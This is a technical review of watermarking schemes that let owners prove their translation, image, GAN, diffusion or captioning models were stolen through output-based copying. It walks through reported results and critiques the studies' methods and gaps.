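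Starting from a pre-trained model did not help the thief either. He et al. used mBART for translation and BART for summaries, both pre-trained on large amounts of unmarked text. After further training on the marked answers, the p-values were below 10⁻⁹ for translation and 10⁻¹² for summaries. BLEU stayed at 40.4 and ROUGE-L fell from 38.7 to 38.4.

Thieves often have some human-made data, which dilutes the mark. He et al. tested this by replacing a random share of the human translations in the training data with marked ones from the victim. They could still claim ownership when only 10% of the data came from the victim. An earlier scheme by Venugopal et al. (2011), which assigns a secret 0 or 1 to pieces of text and favours translations with more 1s, needed more than 20%.

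In the same comparison, copies picked up the 2011 scheme's bias when it assigned its bits to single words, with p-values below 10⁻⁴ for both translation and summaries. When it assigned them to runs of three words or to whole sentences, the p-values rose above 0.1 and the mark was lost. He and colleagues believe that such patterns are too complex for a copy to imitate. A preference for one adjective over another is a very simple pattern, which helps it pass to the copy but also makes it easy to undo.

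### A periodic signal in the probabilities

Zhao and colleagues designed GINSEW to hide the mark more deeply. A text generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. With GINSEW, the owner changes those probabilities slightly before the model picks a token.

First, the owner randomly splits the vocabulary into two equal groups. When a query arrives, the owner uses a secret key to turn the second token of the input into a number g between 0 and 1, and then computes a wave:

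z = cos(f · g)

The frequency f is part of the key. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the total probabilities of the two groups at some step of the writing. The owner replaces them with:

Q₁′ = (Q₁ + ε(1 + z)) ÷ (1 + 2ε)

Q₂′ = (Q₂ + ε(1 − z)) ÷ (1 + 2ε)

The new totals still add up to 1. The owner then multiplies each token's probability by the same factor as its group's total, so the ranking within each group does not change. The watermark level ε sets how much the probabilities change.

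Zhao and colleagues use ε = 0.2. If the groups start out equal at 0.5, the first group's total probability rises to about 0.64 for inputs where z is 1 and falls to about 0.36 where z is −1. In any single query, this looks like a slight bias toward certain words. Across many queries, the bias swings back and forth as g increases, but only someone with the key can put the queries in the right order to see it.

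As with transcripts, the thief sees no probabilities, but the mark can still pass to the copy because it affects which words the victim model writes. The victim uses more words from the first group when an input has a high z, and the copy learns to favour those words for the same inputs.

To test a suspect model, the verifier sends it many inputs. At each writing step, the verifier records the value of g for the input and the suspect model's total probability for the first group. The verifier drops the steps where that total is low (0.6 or less in one experiment). A Lomb–Scargle periodogram, a method for finding regular cycles in unevenly spaced measurements, shows how strongly the remaining points rise and fall at each frequency. The final score is the average strength close to the secret frequency divided by the average strength elsewhere.

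Zhao and colleagues set the detection threshold at 5. A model stolen from a watermarked translation service scored above 20, and an independently trained one scored close to 0. The pattern in the stolen model disappeared when they used a wrong key.

This test needs the suspect model's probabilities, which a thief has no reason to reveal. Zhao and colleagues assume that a third party, such as a law enforcement agency, has full access to both models. They also tried a version closer to a true black-box check, which uses only the suspect's text and records whether each token belongs to the first group. In one translation experiment, with a copy that chose its words partly at random, this version scored 8.35, which is lower but still above the threshold.

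Quality fell slightly. On two German-to-English collections, BLEU fell from 34.6 to 34.2 and from 30.8 to 30.6. On a task where the model writes the last sentence of a five-sentence story, ROUGE-L fell from 16.5 to 16.1. A lower ε would reduce the loss, but the signal was hard to find when ε was below 0.1.

### Swapping synonyms in the copy's output

A thief who suspects a word-based mark can add a program that randomly replaces words in the copy's output with synonyms. Zhao and colleagues built such a program with a list of 50 synonym sets and tested it against three marks. These included He and colleagues' substitution with two synonyms and CATER, a later variant that chooses the synonym according to the grammar around the word.

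For each mark, the researchers trained 20 stolen models and 30 clean ones, ranked all 50 by the strength of the mark, and scored the ranking with mean average precision. A score of 100 means that every stolen model ranked above every clean one, and a random order would average about 44. The table shows the results on the smaller translation collection.

| Mark | BLEU | Detection score | BLEU after synonym swaps | Detection score after synonym swaps |
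|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 33.9 | 100 | 32.7 | 63.1 |
| CATER | 33.8 | 76.4 | 32.7 | 68.5 |
| Periodic signal | 34.2 | 100 | 33.1 | 87.7 |

Under attack, detection of the word-substitution watermark fell from perfect to not far above chance, while the thief's BLEU score dropped by only 1.2 points. The spelling version is even weaker because the thief can remove it by converting all the text to one spelling system. CATER's rule is harder to spot, but the copied models learned it less well, so detection was poor even without an attack. The periodic signal held up best because it is spread over the whole vocabulary, and many words have no suitable synonym. It also scored 86.9 on the larger translation dataset and 93.2 on stories.

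Swapping single words is a mild form of paraphrasing. A thief could instead have another model rewrite the collected answers from scratch before training on them. That model would choose most of the words, so either mark would probably weaken much more, but the answers would also lose some of the quality the thief paid for.

### Diluting the mark and shrinking the copy

The periodic signal is more sensitive to dilution than the word habit. Zhao and colleagues could detect it reliably when at least half of the copy's training data carried the mark, and they list smaller shares as a limitation. The word habit needed 10% in tests by He and colleagues. The two groups used different tests, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to matter. The word habit would work better against a thief with plenty of human translations, and the periodic signal would work better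 against one with a good synonym program.

The watermark is also harder to detect in small copies. Detection was perfect for BART, mBART and Transformers with four or six layers in both the encoder and decoder, but for a Transformer with two layers in each, the detection score fell to 64.4 on translation and 53.7 on stories. That copy's BLEU was 33.2, against 34.2 for the six-layer copy, so a thief could lose most of the watermark and keep nearly all of the quality. Zhao and colleagues suspect that small networks lack the capacity to learn the hidden signal, but still conclude that their method works regardless of the copy's design.

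Stopping the training early is a worse option for the thief, because in the experiments the watermark signal grew stronger over the same rounds of training in which the copy's writing improved.

These results come from translation, summaries, captions and five-sentence stories, where the range of reasonable outputs is fairly narrow. Chatbots are far larger than any model in these experiments and answer open-ended questions, often in many languages and styles. A watermark made of English adjectives would not appear in computer code, so a thief who wants a coding assistant might never copy the watermark. Zhao and colleagues' test also assumes that the thief copies the model once and doesn't update it afterwards.

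An inherited mark is also evidence only that a model trained on the service's text, which can happen without querying the service. Customers publish translations and summaries on the web, and a developer who collects web pages may unknowingly train on them. A few marked pages in a large collection probably would not matter. But a company that trained a small model mainly on one publisher's machine-translated articles could fail the word test without using the translation service.

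## What changes when the model outputs an image?

A model that outputs pictures has no class label to use as the secret answer, so its owner can instead make a particular picture the target output, or hide a mark in every picture the model produces. Yang and colleagues used the first method when they extended DeepTracer, and later ComMark, to a small network called an autoencoder.

### Copying an autoencoder

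An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, called the code, and its decoder rebuilds the picture from the code. The code is too short to hold every pixel, so the network has to learn what the pictures have in common. Training needs no labels because the input is also the correct output. In Virtual Labs' teaching exercise *Autoencoders for Representation Learning*, students train one autoencoder to reproduce Fashion MNIST images and another to turn noisy pictures into clean ones.

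To steal an autoencoder V, a thief trains a copy S to return the same pictures as V for the queries x₁ to x_N. The usual way is to minimise the pixel error:

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖S(xᵢ) − V(xᵢ)‖²

The model returns a whole image with no labels or probabilities, so the distinction between soft and hard labels disappears. On Fashion MNIST, each image consists of 784 brightness values.

A real thief would have little reason to steal an autoencoder by querying it. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so anyone who has the pictures can train one without the victim's help. The experiments are useful mainly as a small-scale stand-in for theft from services whose answers are expensive to produce.

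### A picture as the secret answer

Yang and colleagues write that other kinds of data need only minor changes to how the owner builds DeepTracer's watermark samples. For an autoencoder, the samples can stay the same because they are still pictures, but the steps that rely on class labels have to change. The paper does not describe the substitutes it used for those steps, so the last column below lists natural ones.

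| Step in DeepTracer | For a classifier | Possible substitute for an autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Choose source classes | Cluster the class centres | The same, since Fashion MNIST has class labels |
| Choose the target | The class a clean model finds least likely | A picture unlike anything a clean model returns for the grids |
| Watermark loss | Classification loss with the secret label | Pixel error between the output and the target picture |
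| Coupling loss | Distance to class centres | Distance between the codes of the grids and of pictures resembling the target |
| Filter the samples | Keep grids that get the target label | Keep grids whose outputs are close enough to the target |

ComMark needs fewer changes. The owner compresses pictures as before and trains the network to output the target picture for each one, but the pairwise loss needs a new rule for which pictures to group together. An accidental trigger is also easier to notice, because a customer may overlook one wrong label but not a picture unrelated to the input.

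The appendices that report these tests do not identify the target picture for either design. This is a serious gap, because the choice affects how hard the watermark is to pass on and how to read its score. If the target was an ordinary garment, the copy had already learned to draw similar things from the thief's queries, but if it was a logo, it is hard to see how the copy could have learned to draw it from training pictures that contained nothing like it. A garment on a black background would also score higher by chance, because matching empty areas raise SSIM.

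| Design and model | SSIM on ordinary pictures | SSIM on watermark samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTracer, victim | 0.7258 | 0.9866 |
| DeepTracer, stolen with Knockoff | 0.7092 | 0.7983 |
| ComMark, victim | 0.7155 | 0.9707 |
| ComMark, stolen | 0.7042 | 0.6831 |
| ComMark, victim after fine-tuning | 0.7289 | 0.6923 |

Both victim models had learned the watermark almost perfectly. For ComMark this is mildly surprising, because its trigger is the absence of fine detail, and autoencoders tend to lose fine detail anyway. The network must have encoded the difference between a compressed image and an ordinary one.

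Copying weakened the watermark much more than it hurt performance on the ordinary task. ComMark's copy still scored far above the clean model's 0.2569, so some of the watermark transferred. DeepTracer's copy scored higher, at 0.7983, but Yang and colleagues report no clean model for this task, so it is unclear how much of that score comes from the watermark.

The ordinary scores are poor evidence that the copies were useful, because a program that returned its input unchanged would score 1, better than any network in the table. The scores show only that the copies reproduced garments about as roughly as the victim models did.

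Fine-tuning the victim model damaged ComMark's watermark almost as much as stealing did, unlike in the text tests. Yang and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened the watermark more here than on any of their other six tasks. This may be because their fine-tuning changes only the last layer, which in an autoencoder produces the pixels.

### Is an autoencoder an image generator?

Both papers list this test as "image generation", a term that usually means something else. *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs* (Fei, Xia and colleagues, 2023) uses it for making fully synthetic pictures from random noise, and lists denoising and style transfer as separate tasks. An autoencoder that redraws a shirt is closer to denoising, because it starts from a picture and has one correct output. A generator has no single correct output against which to compute an SSIM score.

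Scale also differs, as a 256-by-256-pixel colour picture contains 196,608 values, about 250 times as many as a Fashion MNIST picture. The autoencoder tests show that a secret picture can partly survive theft of a small image-to-image network, but they provide little evidence about systems that generate pictures from text prompts. Yang and colleagues leave diffusion models, the main type of such system, to future work.

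### Hiding the same mark in every output

An image has room for a hidden mark, unlike a class label. *Deep Model Intellectual Property Protection via Deep Watermarking* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses such marks to protect networks that process images, with two examples: removing rain from photographs and removing ribs from chest X-rays. Training such a network requires target images that are accurate to the pixel, so a thief has good reason to get them from an existing model.

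The owner places a second network, the embedder, after the model. It hides the same picture, such as a logo or a flower, in every output before the customer sees it. To test a suspect model, the verifier runs its ordinary outputs through a third network, the extractor, and checks whether it recovers the hidden picture. Researchers call such schemes "box-free" because the verifier needs neither the weights nor any special inputs.

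The mark is almost invisible. X-rays with a hidden IEEE logo had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 47.29, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1 brightness level out of 255. PSNR is a logarithmic measure of pixel error, and higher is better. Even when Zhang and colleagues magnified the difference between marked and unmarked pictures ten times, they could see no trace of the logo.

### Why a copy reproduces the mark

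Suppose the mark were a fixed pattern δ added to every output. For an input a, the model's own answer is M(a) and the thief receives M(a) + δ. The thief trains the copy S to minimise:

‖S(a) − (M(a) + δ)‖²

A copy that imitates M perfectly but leaves out the mark δ has an error of ‖δ‖² on every picture, which it can remove by adding δ. For example, if the mark makes one pixel 4 levels brighter in every picture, the copy can lower its squared error there by 16 if it does the same. If the mark brightened the pixel in a random half of the pictures and darkened it in the rest, the copy would minimize its average error by leaving the pixel unchanged, so the mark has to be consistent across outputs.

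Zhang and colleagues argue that this guarantees a good copy will learn the mark, but the guarantee is weak in practice, and the experiments are better evidence. In one of their tests, a copy's pictures had a PSNR of 25.40, which is a mean squared error of about 188. The IEEE logo changes an X-ray by a mean squared error of only about 1.2. Leaving out a mark that faint would increase such a copy's error by less than 1%, so training would push the copy only weakly to learn it. The real embedder also adapts the mark to each picture instead of adding a fixed pattern.

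### Training the extractor in two stages

In the first stage, the owner trains the embedder and extractor together, using two groups of losses. The embedding losses keep the marked picture close to the original. They compare the two pixel by pixel, compare the features that a pre-trained network finds in them, and penalise marks that another network can detect. The extraction losses are:

ℓ_wm = (1/N) Σ ‖R(b′) − δ‖²

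ℓ_clean = (1/N) Σ ‖R(a) − δ₀‖² + (1/N) Σ ‖R(b) − δ₀‖²

ℓ_cst = Σ ‖R(x) − R(y)‖²

R is the extractor, δ is now the hidden logo, δ₀ is a blank picture and N is the number of pixels. The input to the protected model is a, b is an unmarked output and b′ is its marked version, and x and y are any two marked pictures. The first loss trains the extractor to recover the logo from marked pictures, the second trains it to return a blank picture for unmarked ones, and the third trains it to return the same result for all marked pictures.

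When Zhang and colleagues removed the clean loss, the extractor found a watermark in pictures that had none. Without the consistency loss, the extractor recovered only a faint logo or nothing from the outputs of stolen models.

A copy reproduces the mark less cleanly than the embedder does, so the first stage alone is not enough. In the second stage, the owner freezes the embedder, trains one practice copy on marked outputs, and trains the extractor further on that copy's images. Unlike T2S, this step leaves the victim model unchanged.

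### Copies with other designs and losses

Zhang and colleagues imitated a thief with different data by training the rain-removal copies on photographs from another collection and the X-ray copies on X-rays that the owner had not used. They counted an extraction as successful if the normalised correlation between the recovered picture and the true logo was above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the share of successes. The practice copy was a U-Net, a network with direct connections between its early and late layers, trained to minimise squared error. "Adversarial" means that the thief also trained the copy to fool a network trained to detect fakes.

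| Stolen model | X-rays, both stages | X-rays, first stage only | Rain, both stages | Rain, first stage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain convolutional, squared error | 93% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 9 residual blocks, squared error | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 16 residual blocks, squared error | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| U-Net, squared error | 100% | 0% or 27% | 100% | 0% |
| U-Net, absolute error | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
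| U-Net, absolute error and adversarial | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| U-Net, squared error and adversarial | 100% | 44% | 99% | 0% |
| U-Net, feature difference and adversarial | 71% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the second stage, and training on one design was enough to read the mark in several others. The entry is "0% or 27%" because the paper reports that setting twice, with different results. The same X-rays also gave 88% or 0% when a small classifier, instead of the correlation, was used to judge the extracted picture, so the first-stage results are probably unstable.

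A stolen copy that performs poorly can lose the watermark. When Zhang and colleagues varied the width of the plain convolutional copy from 8 to 256 channels, its PSNR rose from 20.77 to 23.55 and the success rate of watermark extraction rose from 3% to 99%. The narrowest copy failed completely at removing ribs, so it would be of little use to a thief.

An older method that hides 64 bits in the pixels survived in only one of the four copy designs tested, a U-Net, and HiDDeN, an earlier neural image watermark, survived in none. A watermark designed to withstand ordinary editing may not survive the training of a new model.

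The tests for false accusations have a gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second stage works across designs partly because image networks leave similar flaws in their pictures. But all the pictures from copied networks used to train the extractor were marked, so it could have learned to treat the flaws themselves as a sign of the watermark. Testing the extractor on a rain-removal network that a competitor had trained independently would settle this, but the paper reports no such test.

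### Removing the mark before training the copy

A thief who suspects a hidden mark can alter the pictures before training on them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reliably withstand random cropping and resizing, because these break the consistency that the thief's model has to learn.

At first, a thief could also defeat the correlation test by adding another watermark on top. With three different marks from the thief, the share of the copies' pictures that passed the test fell from 100% to 0%. Training the owner's extractor on pictures that carry a second mark brought the rate back to between 99% and 100%. The thief's own extractor can still find the thief's mark, so the owner also needs something like a time-stamped commitment to show whose mark came first.

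An, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder Gradient Shields*, describe a more targeted attack on owners who let outsiders query the extractor to check pictures. The thief trains a removal network, T, that takes a marked picture Y and minimises:

β₁‖R(T(Y)) − δ₀‖² + β₂‖T(Y) − Y‖²

The first term pushes the extractor R towards returning a blank, and the second keeps the picture close to the original. The weights β₁ and β₂ balance the two. To train T, the thief needs to know how small changes in a picture affect the extractor's output, and can estimate this from many queries. The thief then trains a copy of the model without the watermark on the cleaned pictures.

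The proposed defence slightly changes the extractor's input, its output or the signals in one of its layers. Honest users see almost no difference, but the thief's training receives misleading directions and fails. An and colleagues report that the defence stopped this attack in every setting they tested, on rain removal and image generation, even when they gave the thief exact directions instead of estimates. An owner could also keep the extractor private, but then others would have to trust the owner's account of what it finds.

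### Generators that draw from noise

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which produces pictures, against a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Some GANs transform an existing picture, and others start from random noise. A thief copying the second kind may have only the output pictures, without the inputs that produced them.

Fei and colleagues train the generator itself to hide a 100-bit string in every picture it makes. They first train an embedder and a decoder for hidden bits, then freeze the decoder. Next, they train the generator further with an added loss that is small when the decoder reads the owner's bits from the generator's pictures.

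Their main concern is a thief who has the weights and changes them. An ordinary loss may be low only at one exact setting of the weights, so even a small change destroys the watermark. Fei and colleagues look for a wide flat minimum, a region of settings where the watermark loss stays low throughout. At each step they add random noise to the weights four times, compute the watermark loss for each noisy version, and update the real weights θ using the average:

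θ ← θ − (α/k) Σᵢ ∇L_w(θ + εᵢ) − β∇L_G(θ)

L_w is the watermark loss, L_G is the generator's ordinary loss, εᵢ is the random noise, k is 4, and α and β set the size of the two updates.

The tests on modified weights covered four GANs, including StyleGAN2, which generates faces from noise. After about 5,000 steps of further training without the watermark loss, StyleGAN2 still got more than 80% of the watermark's bits right. About 100 steps were enough to remove two older watermarks. Setting the smallest 20% of the weights to zero left the new watermark intact but roughly doubled the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones.

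Fei and colleagues used only CycleGAN, which turns photographs into Monet-style paintings, to test copies trained on a model's outputs. They trained each copy on pairs of inputs and outputs. An unmarked picture should match about half of the watermark's bits by chance. The table compares their method with an earlier one from the same group and with one by Yu and colleagues, who put the mark in the GAN's training pictures.

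| Watermark | Same design, squared error | Same design, adversarial loss added | U-Net, squared error | U-Net, adversarial loss added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide flat minimum | 79.3% | 72.2% | 78.6% | 72.5% |
| Earlier method, same group | 72.7% | 66.2% | 70.4% | 66.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | 73.5% | 68.6% | 73.6% | 66.0% |

All the copies inherited part of the mark, although none came close to the victim's 99.8%. The adversarial loss weakened the mark, probably because it pulls the copy's pictures towards real paintings, which have no mark. It is less clear why a flat minimum should help, since the copy has its own weights. Training with noisy weights may have produced a stronger or more regular mark in the pictures.

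Matching 72 bits out of 100 is useful evidence. If each bit is independent and an unmarked picture matches it half the time, a cut-off of 65 bits would wrongly flag about 2 unmarked pictures in 1,000 and catch about 96% of marked pictures that average 72.2% accuracy. The verifier can also test many pictures. But the cut-offs that Fei and colleagues list for looser tests are too low. They list 55 bits for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but their own formula gives a rate of about 18% at that cut-off.

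Yu and colleagues did not steal StyleGAN2 through its outputs, but their method provides indirect evidence about noise-based generators. A GAN trained on marked pictures closely resembles a thief's GAN trained on pictures from a marked service. In runs by Fei and colleagues, a StyleGAN2 trained this way reproduced 85.4% of the mark's bits. The comparison is imperfect because a dedicated embedder had marked every training picture, while a thief might mix in unmarked photographs.

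### Diffusion models

A diffusion model begins with random noise and removes it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. Most ownership watermarks for these models work like the secret pictures above. The owner trains the model to respond to a rare word in the prompt. A model marked with WatermarkDM then returns a picture the owner chose, and one marked with SleeperMark returns a picture containing hidden bits.

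Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Cert-LAS* that the rare words are easy to spot. They used a language model to score how unexpected each word in a prompt was, and both methods' prompts scored above 95% on their suspicion scale. They also found that changes to SleeperMark's weights in the worst possible direction damaged detection at a thirtieth of the size that random changes needed.

Cert-LAS therefore uses no secret word. The owner keeps an unmarked copy of the diffusion model as a private classifier. To classify a picture x, the owner adds noise η to it and measures how well the private model predicts that noise when given each possible prompt y:

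E(x, y) = average of ‖η − ε(x_t, y)‖²

p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) ÷ Σ_c exp(−E(x, c))

Here x_t is the noisy picture, ε is the model's prediction, and c runs over the possible prompts, such as "cat" and "dog". The prompt that gives the smallest error gets the highest probability. The owner then trains the public model so that the private classifier misclassifies its pictures, for instance by labeling its cats as dogs, while people see ordinary cats. A separate loss keeps the pictures similar to the original model's.

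During training, the owner also adds random noise to the weights, with more noise in the layers that change most in fine-tuning. The verifier adds noise to the suspect model's weights in the same way and checks whether the private classifier gives the secret result significantly more often than for an unmarked model. Qi and colleagues prove that the check still succeeds after any change to the weights within a certain distance.

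**Tests on modified weights.** Qi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly released model from 2022. After 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning on four image datasets, they measured the detection rate at a threshold meant to flag one unmarked model in a million. WatermarkDM fell to 0 on all four datasets, while SleeperMark scored between 0.984 and 0.995 and Cert-LAS between 0.991 and 1.000. Under deliberate attack, Cert-LAS stayed above 0.965 at a strength where the other methods failed completely.

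**Copies trained on outputs.** The Cert-LAS proof cannot cover a network that a thief trains from scratch on the owner's outputs, because its weights need not be close to the owner's. The removal attacks in the Cert-LAS experiments all start from the marked weights, and the verifier needs the suspect's weights to add noise to them.

A model that a thief trains on a service's pictures would probably not inherit the WatermarkDM or SleeperMark watermark, because ordinary prompts do not contain the rare word. The Cert-LAS watermark is more likely to carry over, since it is in ordinary pictures of cats and dogs. But the thief would have to buy enough of those pictures, and the copy would have to reproduce a difference that people cannot see.

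## What changes when the model describes a picture?

A captioning model writes a sentence about a photograph. An owner can build the watermark samples from pictures, as for a classifier, but the target output has to be a sentence. The DeepTracer and ComMark papers each include one captioning test, and two other groups have tried quite different protections.

### One word at a time

Both tests use a captioner with two parts. The first is a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network for classifying photographs. Without its final classification layer, it turns a picture into numbers, X, instead of a label. The second part is an LSTM, the kind of network with a memory that Jia and colleagues used for spoken commands. It writes the caption one word at a time:

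hₜ = LSTM(X, wₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

pₜ = F(hₜ)

Here wₜ₋₁ is the previous word. The hidden state h and the memory cell m are lists of numbers that the network updates after every word. F turns the hidden state into a probability for each word in the vocabulary. The model picks a word, feeds it back in and continues until it picks the end-of-sentence marker.

To steal the captioner, a thief sends it photographs, stores the captions and trains a copy S to minimise:

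−Σₜ log S(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

The words w₁, w₂ and so on are the victim's caption for photograph x. If the caption is "a dog runs on the beach", the copy receives the photograph and the word "a", and training raises the probability it gives to "dog". Then it receives the photograph and "a dog", and training raises the probability of "runs". A thief who sees only the caption is in much the same position as one who sees only hard labels, although a sentence reveals more than a single class.

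During training, the copy receives the victim's previous words, but afterwards it receives its own, so one wrong word can make the rest of the caption wrong. Suppose the target sentence is "this is my trigger set image". If the copy opens with "a" instead of "this", it will probably continue with an ordinary caption, such as "a man in a white shirt".

Two copies with about the same average accuracy per word can fail in different ways. If a copy gets each word of a ten-word target right 97% of the time when the earlier words are right, it completes the sentence 74% of the time. If it instead gets the first word right 80% of the time and each later word 99% of the time, it completes the sentence 73% of the time, and about three-quarters of its failures happen at the first word.

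### What the stolen captioners kept

Both tests used MS-COCO, and all the scores are BLEU-4.

| Design and model | Ordinary pictures | Watermark samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepTracer, victim | 0.1589 | 0.9377 |
| DeepTracer, stolen with Knockoff | 0.1305 | 0.7635 |
| ComMark, clean model | 0.1599 | 0.0711 |
| ComMark, victim | 0.1512 | 0.9138 |
| ComMark, stolen | 0.1386 | 0.7925 |
| ComMark, victim after fine-tuning | 0.1453 | 0.7915 |

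The ComMark result is easier to interpret because Yang and colleagues also tested a clean model. On the compressed photographs, the stolen copy scored 0.7925 and the clean model 0.0711. The stolen copy's score was about 86% of the way from the clean model's to the victim's. By the same measure, ComMark's stolen autoencoder reached only about 60%, so the watermark survived better in captions than in generated pictures.

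The DeepTracer test has no clean model for comparison. Yang and colleagues also do not explain how they made the watermark samples. A grid of four photographs would be the natural choice, but many MS-COCO photographs show several objects and have no single class. The step that picks four source classes would therefore need a substitute.

As with the autoencoder, fine-tuning damaged ComMark's watermark about as much as stealing did. In a captioner, the last layer, which the thief retrains, chooses the words, so a small change there could spoil the opening of the target sentence. Captioning was the only one of ComMark's seven extra tasks on which fine-tuning lowered the victim's ordinary score, from 0.1512 to 0.1453.

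### A BLEU-4 score of 0.16 is low

In 2020, Lim and colleagues trained a captioner from the same two components, with an attention mechanism that lets the LSTM focus on a different part of the picture for each word. Unprotected, it scored 0.3114 on MS-COCO, about twice the clean model's score in the ComMark test. Two stronger designs from 2017 and 2018, SCST and Up-Down, scored 0.3387 and 0.3603 in the same paper. Current vision-language models can write a paragraph about a photograph and answer questions about it, so the captioners in the watermark tests are even further behind them.

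Differences in scoring may explain some of the gap. Neither watermark paper reports how many of the five human captions for each photograph it used as references, and BLEU falls with fewer references. But the scoring would have to differ a great deal to explain a factor of two.

A developer wouldn't need to steal a captioner this weak, because they could train a better one from public data. The weakness also makes it hard to tell whether the copies were useful. In tests by Lim and colleagues, one protection method lowered BLEU-4 by only 6.5% but made the captions visibly worse, reducing "a woman wearing a hat and a scarf" to "a woman". DeepTracer's copy lost 18% of its victim's BLEU-4, and ComMark's lost 8%.

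A weak victim could also make the watermark look stronger than it would be in practice. Poor captioners tend to give many photographs the same few stock captions, which are easy to copy and may leave more of the network free to learn the secret sentence. But a thief copying a good captioner has to imitate it more closely and might pick up more of the watermark. The experiments cannot show which effect is larger, so they support only the conclusion that a secret sentence can survive the theft of a small, poor captioner.

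### Why one sentence may be easier to pass on than good captioning

In both tests, the copies scored about 0.13 on the ordinary task and almost 0.8 on the watermark, though these scores are not directly comparable. The watermark may be easier to learn because the copy only has to recognise one kind of picture and produce one fixed sentence, whereas captioning requires a different sentence for every photograph. After the first few words of the fixed sentence, each word almost determines the next. Neither paper tests this explanation.

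This inference explains how a network could learn the sentence, but not where the copy got it. As with a secret logo, it is hard to see how a copy could learn an unusual sentence that never appears in the answers the thief collected.

The target may have been an ordinary caption that the victim also gave to some of the thief's photographs. ComMark's clean model scored 0.0711, which suggests that the target shares some four-word phrases with normal captions, unless the scoring program added a correction for missing matches.

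The victim model may also have mistakenly captioned some ordinary photographs with the secret target sentence, because ComMark's trigger is a form of JPEG compression and MS-COCO photographs are JPEG files. If it did this for a few photographs in a hundred, its score on ordinary photographs would hardly change, but the thief would collect many copies of the sentence. Counting how often the sentence appears in the captions the thief collected would show whether this happened, but neither paper gives that count or prints the sentence.

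### A secret key in the hidden state

Lim and colleagues protect the captioner itself. They first tested the passport, a method for classifiers that adds layers meant to work properly only with the owner's secret input. On captions, it hurt the owner's model, lowering the CIDEr-D score from 94.30 to 84.45 on MS-COCO and from 41.80 to 28.22 on Flickr30k, a smaller set of captioned photographs. With a forged passport, the model still scored 83.00 and 26.50, so the method barely hindered a thief.

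One captioning study concludes that watermarking frameworks for classifiers are not enough for captioning, arguing that a captioner has to connect what is in the picture to a language model, while a classifier only has to separate classes. But the study tested only the passport, a white-box method, so the experiment shows little about secret-answer watermarks like DeepTracer.

Their own method combines a secret key K with the hidden state before every word, by adding or multiplying the two lists of numbers element by element:

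hₜ = LSTM(X, wₜ₋₁, K ⊗ hₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

The owner makes the key from a string of text. Similar letters have similar binary codes, so the owner also multiplies the result by a random list of 1s and −1s to make different keys differ more. Because each hidden state feeds into the next, the error from a wrong key builds up from word to word. With a key that was 75% correct, the multiplication version lost almost half of its CIDEr-D score on MS-COCO, and some of its captions became "a man and a man and a man".

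The owner can also hide a signature in the signs of the hidden state, using an extra loss:

L = Σᵢ max(γ − hᵢgᵢ, 0)

Each gᵢ is a secret 1 or −1, and γ is a small positive margin. The loss is 0 only when every hᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and is at least γ in size. To check ownership, the verifier runs a picture through the model, reads the signs of the hᵢ and converts them back into text, such as the owner's name.

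| Model | CIDEr-D, MS-COCO | SPICE, MS-COCO | CIDEr-D, Flickr30k | SPICE, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.30 | 17.44 | 41.80 | 11.98 |
| Passport | 84.45 | 15.32 | 28.22 | 9.98 |
| Key added | 91.40 | 17.13 | 40.07 | 11.57 |
| Key multiplied | 91.60 | 17.17 | 40.17 | 11.67 |

The key reduced quality far less than the passport did, but it worked less well on stronger captioners. With SCST, the correct key lowered CIDEr-D from 111.33 to 101.87, and a forged key lowered it only to 90.53. A thief with a forged key would still have a model almost as good as the unprotected one in the table.

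Lim and colleagues tested forged keys, pruning and fine-tuning, but not model stealing. Pruning 60% of the weights left more than 84% of the signature readable on both datasets, while fine-tuning on the other dataset reduced the readable share from about 100% to about 70%. All of these attacks start from the victim's weights. A thief who only buys captions and trains a copy on them needs no key, because the service applies it before answering. The copy has its own hidden state, which need not reproduce the secret signs.

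The paper also describes a black-box check in which a red patch on a photograph triggers a fixed caption, but reports no results for it. That watermark would probably disappear in a stolen copy, since the thief's photographs would rarely contain the patch.

### Word substitution in captions

For captioning, He and colleagues tested a watermark on models that thieves had trained on the victim's answers. The watermark is a secret preference between synonyms or spellings, as in their translation work, rather than a secret picture. The set-up matched their main translation test, except that the victim's and thieves' models received picture features that an earlier captioning system had computed from MS-COCO photographs.

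| Mark | Hit rate | p-value | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Near chance | Above 0.1 | 19.5 |
| Spelling | 1.00 | Below 10⁻³ | 19.5 |
| One substitute per adjective | 1.00 | Below 10⁻¹² | 19.4 |
| Two substitutes per adjective | 1.00 | Below 10⁻¹⁴ | 19.3 |
| 2011 scheme, single words | 0.61 | Below 10⁻³ | 19.2 |

In captioning, the copies followed the secret preference every time, compared with 87% to 92% of the time for synonyms in translation. Captions are short and use a small vocabulary, which may make the preference easier to learn.

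These p-values are based on few words. When every listed word matches, the p-value is 2 × (1/(M + 1))ⁿ, where M is the number of substitutes and n is the number of listed words found. If each reported limit is the nearest power of ten above the p-value, the spelling test used only 11 to 14 words, the test with one substitute used 41 to 44, and the test with two used 30 to 32.

In a sample this small, a few common adjectives can dominate. If 42 matches came from six adjectives that each appeared seven times, a model that treats each adjective consistently would have about a 1 in 64 chance of matching them all by luck. An owner would therefore need to count distinct words as well as total matches.

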